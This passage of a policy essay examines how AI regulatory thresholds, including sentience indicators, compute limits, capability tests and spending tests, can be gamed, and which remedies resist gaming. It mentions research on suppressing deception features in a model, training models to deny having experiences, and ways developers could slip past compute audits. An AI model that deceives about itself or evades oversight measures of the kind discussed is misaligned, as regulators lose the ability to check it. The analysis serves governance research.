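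Another indicator comes from global workspace theory. Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here's How We Can Tell* explains that the theory treats the mind as many specialised modules, for tasks such as seeing and hearing, that work in parallel and share information through a single workspace. The workspace has limited capacity, so the modules compete for it. Suppose a household robot has separate modules for vision, speech and movement. If its vision module detects a falling glass and that information displaces everything else in the workspace, the robot can both shout a warning and reach for the glass. An assessor would look for a limited-capacity workspace and check that the information in it reaches every module.

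Agency is easier to build. A system has agency if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs to pursue goals, especially when those goals conflict. For example, a delivery robot might learn to return to its charger when its battery is low, even with a parcel waiting.

Meeting an indicator makes consciousness more likely, by an amount that depends on how plausible the underlying theory is. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that computational functionalism is true and, if it is, a 20 per cent chance that a global workspace is enough for consciousness. On these grounds alone, a robot with a complete workspace has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. If the assessor gives functionalism only a 5 per cent chance, the figure for the same robot is 1 per cent. In a later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin, Long and colleagues present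 indicators as a way to inform such estimates. Comșa (2026) points out in *AI and Consciousness* that the theories also conflict, so a system may count as conscious under one but not another.

Consciousness is also broader than sentience, because a system might experience colours without anything feeling good or bad to it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions a separate list of indicators for good and bad experiences. A welfare law would need such a list because only a being with these experiences can suffer.

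### The gaming problem

Unlike crabs and octopuses, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of pain, fear and grief. They reproduce what a person might say whether or not they feel anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, although it can happen without anyone intending it.

Comșa describes an obvious case of imitation, in which language models asked how they wrote a text claimed to have read a passage aloud to check its flow. The philosopher David Chalmers considered several apparent signs of consciousness in language models, including their reports of it and their skill in conversation, and found none to be strong evidence, according to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025).

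Looking inside the model only partly solves the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers published evidence that one of the company's models has internal representations that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour. They cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. A model needs some representation of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next, and it could learn one from novels.

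A model's denials of consciousness are no more reliable than its claims to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash said no when Comșa asked whether it was conscious. She thinks this answer very probably came from the later stages of training, in which companies shape how a model talks about itself. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, a commentary on the indicator research, says that human text pushes models towards claiming consciousness, while company instructions push them towards denying it.

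Cameron Berg and his team at AE Studio found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be conscious more often when the team suppressed internal features associated with deception, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*. The model's usual denials may be dishonest, as the title suggests, or suppressing those features may have weakened the effect of Meta's training, so that the model fell back on what people write about themselves. Either way, engineers can change what a model says about its experience without knowing whether it has any.

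A law could give more weight to signs of sentience that nobody designed. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) compares Replika, a companion app built to seem emotional, with OpenClaw, an AI agent built to carry out tasks. OpenClaw agents have written autobiographical posts on a social network, although nobody designed them to. Mikeda considers such unplanned behaviour better evidence than behaviour that was designed. It is only somewhat better, because the models behind these agents have learned from many human autobiographies.

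### Removing the signs on purpose

The gaming problem makes a system look sentient when it may not be. A developer facing a sentience threshold would have an incentive to make a system look less sentient than it is. Both can happen at once, since a company might sell a chatbot on its emotional warmth while arranging for it to fail the legal test.

Training a model to deny having experiences is the easiest way to keep it below a legal sentience threshold that counts self-reports. This training changes what the model says about itself and need not change much else, so it would be gaming the measurement if the model were sentient. If the model is not sentient, the training makes its self-reports more accurate. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, recommends it for language models that are not conscious.

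A developer could also change the architecture. In November 2026 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed "qualiaphobic" AI, designed to have as little potential for consciousness as possible. *Introducing* (Hoel, 2026) lists three approaches: altering a model until the popular theories of consciousness no longer apply to it, breaking up any experience it might have, or moving its design closer to something that almost nobody thinks is conscious, such as a lookup table.

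A lookup table stores a ready-made answer for every possible input. It would be a convincing case of a system without experience, but nobody could build one to replace a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs 100 tokens long is

100,000^100 = 10^500

which far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system could only move part of the way towards a lookup table, and nobody knows how far would be enough.

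Hoel wants to make it more certain that AI models are not conscious, and he rejects merely training them to deny consciousness. He does not aim to help companies avoid legal duties, but he plans to publish the techniques, and a company could use them to keep a model from meeting a legal test for sentience. Altering a model until a theory of consciousness no longer applies to it removes sentience if the theory is right, but may remove only the indicator of sentience if the theory is wrong.

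Mikeda advises developers to check planned features against a list of welfare-related dimensions before they build, so they can add safeguards early. A less scrupulous developer could use the same check to decide which feature to leave out. For example, giving a chatbot memory that lasts between conversations moves it towards one of Mikeda's thresholds. A developer could drop the memory, or keep it and weaken another feature that customers value less.

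### A law triggered by four of six indicators

Suppose a law requires welfare monitoring and an ethical review for any AI system that meets at least four of these six indicators:

- recurrent processing
- a global workspace
- monitoring of its own confidence
- a model of its own attention
- flexible pursuit of goals
- internal signals that work like pleasure and pain

Suppose a law applies to AI systems that meet at least four indicators of sentience, and a company's new system meets four: recurrence, a workspace, confidence monitoring and flexible goals. The system counts as recurrent because it sends information through the same block of layers ten times before each answer. The engineers replace this loop with ten copies of the block in a row. The system still performs the same calculations in the same order and gives identical answers, but it is no longer recurrent because no stage sends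 its output back to an earlier one. It now meets only three indicators, so the company has no duties under the law.

A better-drafted law might treat ten identical copies as a loop, but engineers could then retrain the copies so that each differed slightly.

What the company has done morally depends on a fact that nobody can observe.

| What is true of the system | Effect of removing the loop | How to describe the company's response |
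|---|---|---|
| It was sentient, and its sentience depended on the loop | The sentience ends | Compliance, because the risk of suffering is gone |
| It was sentient for some other reason | The sentience stays, but the law no longer protects the system | Regulatory arbitrage |
| It was never sentient | Nothing of moral importance changes | Avoidance of a duty that protected nobody |

The regulator would see the same design documents and the same count of three in every case. The system's answers would not help, because they are the same before and after the change. Internal emails would show the company's motive, but the motive could be the same whichever description is true. Regulators of cars and firms can check a second measurement, such as a fuel meter or a payroll record, but nobody has one for sentience. To tell the three cases apart, the regulator would need a well-supported account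 of what causes sentience. For a similar reason, experiments could not settle the dispute over altered nuclear transfer.

Suppose the system had a 2 per cent chance of being sentient and, if it was, there was an even chance that its sentience depended on the loop. Removing the loop cuts the probability of sentience to 1 per cent. This reduces expected suffering, but it takes the company from full duties to none.

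Even this estimate may be too favorable to the company, which will choose whichever indicator is cheapest to remove. The case for using these indicators assumes computational functionalism. If that theory is true, a feature that engineers can remove without changing any calculation is unlikely to cause sentience. The law could also make AI less reliable if companies remove more important features. For example, a system that no longer monitors its own confidence may give wrong answers without warning.

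Counting the indicators also takes judgement. Mikeda's proposal, the closest real counterpart to this law, scores systems on five dimensions: consciousness, good and bad feelings, self-awareness, a continuing sense of self, and agency. In one version, a system that reaches the first level on three dimensions enters a second stage, which elsewhere in the proposal brings welfare monitoring and ethical review. Mikeda finds that OpenClaw has reached the first level for self-awareness and sense of self and is approaching the second level for agency. It has presumably passed the first level for agency too, which would make three dimensions, but Mikeda still places it in the first stage. A company's lawyers and a regulator would argue over such a score if money were at stake.

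### Schwitzgebel's excluded middle

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would prefer that developers not build systems whose sentience is in doubt. He imagines a man called Sam who loses his job and can no longer afford the subscription for Joy, a companion chatbot that pleads not to be deleted. Joy is sentient according to some theories but not others, so Sam may be killing a friend if he sacrifices too little for her, or ruining his life for a machine that feels nothing if he sacrifices too much.

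Schwitzgebel's "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle" tells developers to build either systems that are clearly not conscious or systems that clearly deserve moral consideration. He would have them start with only the first kind, avoiding any system that would be sentient under any leading theory.

Under this policy, the company with the four-of-six system gains nothing by removing one indicator, because a system with three is still a doubtful case. If the company removed enough features to convince experts of every major school that the system is not sentient, it would be doing what Schwitzgebel asks. A law based on his policy would therefore need two thresholds with a prohibited zone between them, and the lower threshold would be much stricter than four indicators out of six.

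The difficulty with the policy is how much of the industry it would prohibit. Schwitzgebel's 2026 draft book, *AI and Consciousness*, argues that experts do not know whether advanced AI will soon be conscious, and Hoel thinks the case for AI consciousness has become stronger over the past year. A strict version of the policy might already exclude some of the most useful systems. Schwitzgebel presents the policy as default advice and accepts that it could block research that would eventually benefit people or AI systems.

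His second policy, that a system should invite the emotional response its moral status deserves, is easier to enforce. A company that carelessly led Sam to believe that Joy had feelings could have to compensate him for his sacrifices. A court can hear evidence about what Sam believed and what he gave up, although it would still need some accepted view of what Joy is.

### Birch and precautionary duties

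Birch calls his position on AI consciousness centrist because he takes two opposite dangers seriously. Millions of people may wrongly attribute human-like feelings to chatbots that only imitate those feelings, and some AI systems might develop a form of consciousness so unlike ours that we fail to recognise it. Reducing one danger can worsen the other. If every company trained its models to deny having feelings, fewer users would be misled, but people might come to regard conscious AI as absurd and stop looking for it.

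A chatbot's statements about its own sentience seem a poor basis for a legal threshold, whether they affirm or deny it. Birch's work on animals suggests that a realistic possibility of sentience is enough to require proportionate precautions, without proof. British law came to protect crabs on this basis. Zebrafish are protected from a set stage of development, so a researcher can stay below the threshold by ending an experiment at 120 hours. A developer facing Birch's standard would instead have to show that sentience was no longer a realistic possibility.

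Jeff Sebo and Robert Long put the level that deserves moral consideration at about one chance in a thousand, according to Mikeda. The company that removed the loop reduced the chance of sentience from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which is still ten times that level. If each further change also halved the chance, the company would need five changes in total to get below it:

2% ÷ 2^5 ≈ 0.06%

Developers would find it harder to escape a probability threshold by removing a single feature, but the threshold is also harder to apply. Two assessors who disagreed about functionalism reached 10 per cent and 1 per cent for the same robot, and a company would hire an assessor who gave low figures. People also disagree about which probabilities should prompt action. The Regulatory Review's article cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some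 form of inner experience within a decade. The article says precautionary governance is not required at these probabilities, though they are far above Sebo and Long's threshold.

Developers' responses depend largely on how burdensome the precautions are. Mikeda's first stage requires only that developers document their design decisions and avoid gratuitous harm, and few companies would redesign a product to escape that. Higher stages include protection against deletion. The proposal also treats each running copy as a separate subject, so a popular system could have millions of subjects. A developer would then have a strong reason to remove sentience indicators. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any rights for AI would lead towards human disempowerment, and they recommend qualiaphobic designs instead.

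### Suleyman on seemingly conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should not build AI that seems conscious and should keep signs of consciousness to a minimum. He thought companies could soon build such AI with existing methods, by combining fluent emotional language, long memory and claims of inner experience. He saw no evidence that AI systems of the time were conscious, but feared that people would campaign for their rights anyway.

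A law meant to prevent users from falsely believing that an AI system is sentient, rather than to prevent the system's suffering, would reverse the threshold. Developers would have to remove signs of sentience, as New York now requires for children, rather than protect systems that show them. Regulators could check whether the rule worked by asking users what they believed.

A developer could still comply in form only, for example by adding a disclaimer to a chatbot that remains just as affectionate. Companies would also resist removing features such as long memory, because they make an assistant more useful. If Suleyman were wrong about some future system, the rule would have removed signs that might have revealed the mistake.

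### If no present computer could be sentient

Some philosophers and scientists think that today's kinds of computers could not feel anything, whatever program they run. One version of this view, biological naturalism, ties consciousness to non-computational features of living organisms. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, connects it to how a living body regulates itself. Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, agrees, but for a different reason. She treats conscious experience as fundamental and life as its necessary physical sign, and concludes that AI is at best a functional mimic.

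On this view, computational indicators are not evidence of sentience. The company that removed the loop harmed nobody, and the four-of-six law cost money without protecting anyone. A sensible threshold would depend on what a system is made of. It might cover brain organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory, which Comșa describes as a subject of growing debate. A company that built a computer from living neurons might then be covered, while one that simulated the same neurons on ordinary chips would not. A developer that switched from living neurons to ordinary chips would no longer have the legal duty, but if sentience does depend on life, its system would no longer be sentient either.

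The argument gives some support to the bills in Missouri and Ohio, but it applies only to computers like today's, while the bills cover all AI. Legislators would also have to be very sure of the argument to take no precautions. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that no present computer can feel, and who would give a particular system a 20 per cent chance of sentience if some can, should put the overall chance at 2 per cent. That is twenty times the threshold at which Sebo and Long would start considering the system's interests.

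## What the cases share and which rules resist gaming

The table compares the cases by intent, effect and accuracy. For the tax and employment cases, the middle column shows whether people's real income, sales or staff fell.

| Case | Did people mean to stay below the line? | Did the harm or capability fall? | Was the measurement true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani income tax | Yes | Partly | Partly |
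| British VAT | Yes | Unclear | Not always |
| French firms with 49 staff | Yes | Mostly no | Often not |
| Volkswagen diesels | Yes | Not on the road | Only for a car under test |
| European CO2 tests | Often | A little | Yes, for test conditions |
| Japanese weight classes | Yes | No, the heavier cars did more | Yes |
| A800 and H800 chips | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| H20 chip | Yes | For training, but not for running models | Yes |
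| Models below the EU's 10^25 | No evidence | No clear case | Unverified estimates |
| Anthropic's models below 10^26 | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Companies' capability tests | No proven case | Unknown | Depends on test conditions |
| Chatbot Arena | No, they wanted high scores | No | Selective |
| Zebrafish up to 120 hours | Yes, openly | Probably | Yes |
| Rats and mice in US law | No, Congress excluded them | No | Yes |
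| 14-day embryo limit | Yes, by obeying it | Yes | Yes |
| Embryo models before 2025 | Unclear | Not always | Yes, but a poor guide |
| Altered nuclear transfer | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Removing a sentience indicator (invented) | Yes | Nobody can tell | Yes |

Outright false figures are rare in the table and appear mainly where people report on themselves and nobody checks their figures against other records. AI developers also report their own training compute.

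### What makes gaming likely

A large jump in cost at the threshold encourages gaming. When Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax that rose gradually, their incomes stopped clustering just below the points where the tax used to jump.

The best predictor of whether a rule will be gamed is how easily people can change what it measures without changing what it is meant to control. Nvidia slowed one link on a chip, Japanese carmakers added weight to their cars, and French employers reported 49 workers on a form. Training compute is harder to change in this way, though distillation and reinforcement learning make it easier to replace.

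Weak measurement also makes gaming easier. French tax inspectors had little reason to check a firm's headcount, and the old European rules for testing cars allowed manufacturers to use a warm laboratory and a fully charged battery.

The more slowly regulators revise a rule, the longer companies can profit from a product redesigned to avoid it. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China for only about seven months, but the H20 was on the market for more than a year before the US government required a licence.

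### Where the cases disagree

Some cases do not fit this pattern. The EU fines carmakers for each gram of CO2 over their target, so the penalty rises without a jump, yet carmakers gamed the emissions test for years.

The chip rule failed even though the H800's specifications were measured accurately and everyone agreed on them. It failed because it let Nvidia comply by lowering the specification that mattered least.

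A strong incentive doesn't guarantee a response either. More than half of the self-employed Pakistanis who could have taken home more by earning less did not lower their earnings. But Nvidia had a compliant chip ready a month after the first export rule. The developers of the largest models have engineers and lawyers, so they will probably respond more like Nvidia.

The zebrafish researchers deliberately and easily stay below the threshold, but suffering probably still falls because the easiest way to comply is to use younger fish. A threshold can therefore work even when people deliberately avoid crossing it, if the easiest way to stay below it also reduces the harm.

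### Making a threshold harder to game

Legislators can choose from several remedies, which suit the three kinds of AI threshold to different degrees.

| Remedy | Compute | Capability tests | Sentience indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated duties | Good: notify first, test later | Good: more duties at each level | Good: start with record-keeping |
| Triggers joined by "or" | Good: catches efficient models | Good: one low score is not enough | Weak: all the indicators may be wrong |
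| Designation below the line | Good if officials can test the model | Good for suspiciously low scores | Weak: experts will disagree |
| Scheduled updating | Essential | Needed as models outgrow tests | Needed as theories change |
| Measurement in use | Partial: counts later training | Partial: may come too late | Not available |
| Independent audit | Good if records are complete | Good with access to unrestricted versions | Can check the design only |
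| Counting connected firms and models together | Good: adds teachers and affiliates | Good: tests models that work together | Partial: stops a firm from splitting up one system |

Graduated duties replace one large jump in cost with several small ones. In the earlier model of a firm choosing its size, a duty costing 50 held back firms across a range of ten units. Four duties costing 12.5 each, starting at well-separated sizes, would hold back firms across four ranges of five units. Twice as many firms would shrink, but none by more than five units. A firm that stopped below the highest threshold would still owe the duties that began at smaller sizes. However, graduated duties make the law more complicated and add thresholds to enforce.

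If a law applies when any one of several triggers is met, a developer has to stay below all of them to avoid it. Pakistan taxes companies on profits or turnover, whichever produces the higher bill, so a company gains less by inventing costs. The 2022 chip rule instead required two triggers at once, so Nvidia needed to change only one. California's heavier duties likewise apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

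Officials may also have the power to cover a particular product that falls below the threshold, as the European Commission does under the AI Act. This power may not deter anyone if officials seldom use it. In the closest case, Nvidia sold the H20 despite a warning from Commerce Secretary Raimondo. If officials use it often, developers lose the certainty that a published threshold was meant to give.

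Scheduled updates keep a threshold current, but politicians can postpone them, as the proposed delay to Europe's plug-in hybrid formula shows. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition of frontier models that changes with their capabilities. A simpler option is to lower a compute threshold automatically unless legislators vote to stop it. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, the threshold would have to fall by about 40 per cent a year to keep catching equally capable models. Developers could plan for that, but the law would cover more of them each year.

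Measuring products in ordinary use instead of in a laboratory changes little unless the legal duty depends on the new measurements. Road tests greatly reduced nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesels. Fuel meters have not closed the gap between laboratory and on-road CO2 emissions, because the EU still bases carmakers' targets on the laboratory figures.

Regulators can count connected firms and products together to stop owners from splitting them. Britain can treat a pub's food and drink businesses as one, and the US export rule counts linked data centres together. In AI, the accounting principles of Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count an unreleased teacher model along with its student model. The drawback is that someone must investigate who controls each firm or product.

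### Auditing how developers use compute

Requiring outside audits of AI is politically difficult. CSIS reports that New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations, but its sponsors removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Under the final law, developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing all of a company's computing instead of one model's total. The company would log every job's chip-hours and who ran it, convert different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one hypothetical example, 64 per cent of the compute goes to research on capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers.

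A company could relabel capability research as safety research, because much research improves both. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capability research and require the company to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of the projects it placed outside that category. They want the company to publish the figures in documents where false statements have consequences, first in its safety framework under SB 53 and later in its financial disclosures.

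The proposal is meant to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research. In a blog post on the same plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, though they are not very confident in any particular detail. The same logs would also help enforce an ordinary compute threshold, since they would include teacher models, synthetic data and abandoned training runs.

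Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capability research might be using 21 per cent.

That may be acceptable for a cap on a company's overall research but not for a threshold on single models. Suppose a company has a million chips, each as fast in practice as the ones that trained DeepSeek-V3. Six per cent of them is 60,000 chips. At about 340 trillion operations a second each, they would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in

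10^26 ÷ (60,000 × 3.4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.9 million seconds

or about 57 days. An audit with that margin of error could miss a whole frontier model.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development needs an audit of how companies use their compute. Auditors have to confirm that the computers they can see are doing what the company says and that the company has no others. Otherwise it could follow the rules on the visible machines and ignore them elsewhere. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says such an audit is feasible partly because few companies have enough compute to matter.

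Payroll data exposed the French under-reporting. An auditor of AI companies could similarly compare their logs with records made for other purposes, such as chip invoices, cloud invoices and electricity bills. The companies would have to show the auditor commercially sensitive information, though most of it would not need to be made public.

### General anti-avoidance rules

Legislatures cannot foresee every tax avoidance scheme, so some tax laws contain a general rule against abusive arrangements. In 2010 the British government asked the barrister Graham Aaronson to study the idea. He recommended a narrow rule aimed at abusive schemes, according to guidance from Britain's tax authority, HMRC (2020). The resulting General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) applies to arrangements made since 17 July 2013.

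The rule applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", in the words of Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*. Tax advisers call this the double reasonableness test. HMRC must show that nobody could reasonably have thought the scheme reasonable, not just that it was unreasonable. If HMRC succeeds, the taxpayer loses the tax advantage and may owe a penalty of up to 60 per cent of it.

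HMRC refers cases to an independent panel, whose opinions are advisory. The first came out in August 2017, four years after the rule took effect. It concerned an employer that rewarded key staff with gold bullion, and the panel called the arrangements "abnormal and contrived" (Goodall, 2017, *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*). *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (Tax Adviser, 2022) counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80 per cent of them on contrived ways of paying employees. By then, HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying such opinions to taxpayers.

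In its published opinions, the GAAR Advisory Panel has usually sided with HMRC, most recently in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), on another scheme for paying employees. This record does not support the prediction in Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) that a panel drawn from the tax profession would tolerate avoidance. The panel does not always side with HMRC, however. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions an opinion, on repaying a loan through group companies, that explains when arrangements may not be abusive.

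The record is biased in the rule's favour, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer and, according to its *Tax avoidance* (2017), publishes only opinions it can anonymise. It also doesn't show how many schemes the rule deterred. The rule does not apply to VAT, according to Tax Adviser, so Britain needs its separate power to deal with the divided pub.

### A purpose test for model training

A similar rule for AI could treat a model as above the threshold if its developer used arrangements that no reasonable engineer would choose except to avoid the law. It might apply to a company that published its synthetic data the day before training only to keep the data out of the EU's count. It would not apply to a developer that distilled a model to make it cheaper to run, or that found a better algorithm. A purpose test therefore would not stop a threshold from becoming obsolete, which seems to be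 why Anthropic has models below 10^26.

A regulator can apply the test to sentience thresholds without knowing whether a system is sentient. In the invented case of the removed loop, it could ask whether removing the loop had any engineering purpose. But a company might remove a feature because it sincerely wanted to reduce the risk of creating a sentient system, and the law should not punish that.

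The tax rule also has advantages that an AI rule would lack. Promoters sell the same scheme to many people, so one opinion can settle hundreds of cases. HMRC's 3,700 notices come to about 195 for each published opinion. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each trains models in its own way. If a first decision took four years, the model would also be long out of date.

The main objection concerns legal certainty, because a developer needs to know which duties will apply before it spends $70 million on a training run. Tax mistakes are also easier to correct, since a taxpayer can pay the missing amount later with interest, while a developer cannot run a pre-release safety test on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

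A regulator could answer much of this objection by giving binding rulings before training starts. It could also carry the burden of proof, as HMRC does, and impose penalties only for plainly contrived arrangements. Under those conditions, a purpose test is worth having as a backstop, but it would be a poor main rule because most developers need an answer they can work out for themselves.

### Choosing what to measure

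Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after he vetoed SB 1047. The report divides possible thresholds into four types. It recommends checking how early a developer can know the figure a threshold is based on, how easy that figure is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows | Can outsiders verify it? |
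|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Often, from company records |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training | Only with access to computing records |
| The model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Often not, if people can download the model |

No type of threshold does well on every criterion. A test score measures danger more directly than compute does, but it comes too late to govern how the developer trained the model. Bommasani and colleagues start from the principle that the threshold should match the purpose of the law. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use company size, while a rule against misuse should use test results.

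Bommasani and colleagues advise using compute as a first filter rather than on its own. They see more promise in risk tests and observed impact, once people agree on which tests to trust. They also warn against letting companies decide whether a law covers them. "Null compliance" was widespread under an earlier AI law in New York, meaning that outsiders saw no sign of compliance and could not tell whether companies had broken the law or decided that it did not apply. Legislators should be able to change which quantity a law measures as well as the threshold's value.

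They are most sceptical of ordinary measures of company size. A headcount test could miss Anthropic or OpenAI and catch a large retailer that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53, passed three months later, still combined a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would base the threshold on a company's AI spending. Its sample text covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. Legislators could choose another sum, count only compute spending, or cover developers that meet either a research and development spending threshold or a compute spending threshold.

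Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this would cover a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales as soon as it planned to spend more than half of the money in a year. The laboratory could not avoid coverage by training more efficiently or by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because the money counts in either case.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from a single model. A company might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, though each took little compute to train. With rules for companies, regulators also don't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A company could report every few months on any major new capabilities it had found in any of its models.

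They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and the law often regulates the institution. Medicines, by contrast, change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time. They also warn that thresholds based on harmful capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. A spending threshold doesn't have this problem, because a company's duties are the same whatever its tests find.

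Companies could still game a spending threshold. A developer with $1.05 billion in AI research costs might reclassify $60 million of salaries as customer support to fall below a $1 billion threshold. It might also divide the research among several companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators have long experience with such arrangements. Banking law looks at who controls a company, and labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. That is convincing for the leaders, which spend far more than $1 billion, but less so for a company just above the threshold.

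The more serious objection is that small developers can build dangerous models. Even if DeepSeek-V3 cost a hundred times the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported, it would fall below $1 billion. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of a key developer that company-size thresholds may miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to that. They recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the most advanced companies would need special oversight anyway.

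A mixed rule may work better than either approach alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, that the law could apply to any company that trains a single model above 10^26 operations, and that its duties could then cover all the company's risky activities. If Nesov's guess about Anthropic's largest models is right, this rule would also cover Anthropic's smaller models. Adding a power to designate individual models would extend the law to a small developer with a dangerous model.

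### The price of broader triggers

Broader triggers are harder to game, but they also catch more harmless models. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Each trigger in a law catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the triggers' errors are independent.

| When the law applies | Dangerous models caught (of 20) | Harmless models caught (of 980) |
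|---|---|---|
| Two triggers, both needed | 13 | 2 |
| One trigger | 16 | 49 |
| Either of two triggers | 19 | 96 |
| Any of three triggers | 20 | 140 |

Suppose developers learn to game one trigger, so that it catches only 40 per cent of the dangerous models. A law with that trigger alone then catches 8 dangerous models instead of 16. If the law requires both triggers, the number falls from 13 to 6. If either trigger is enough, the number falls only from 19 to 18, because the other trigger still works. Real triggers overlap more, since models with high compute also tend to score well on tests, so adding a second trigger would help less.

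Adding a second trigger, so that meeting either one is enough, catches 3 more dangerous models and 47 more harmless ones. If the duty is to file a form that costs $10,000, covering those harmless models costs $470,000 a year. If it is a long programme of audits and tests that costs $5 million, covering them costs $235 million a year.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it, such as requirements to register a model or document its risks. When a registration rule covers too many models, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but Casper and his coauthors consider that burden negligible compared with the risks of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the regulator, whose few experts could spend their time on harmless models. A simple first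 filter eases that problem only if officials can quickly set most of the forms aside.

For compute and capability thresholds, regulators can gradually improve estimates like those in the table by testing a sample of models on both sides of the line. They cannot do that for sentience, because they have no test that would show which systems had needed protection.
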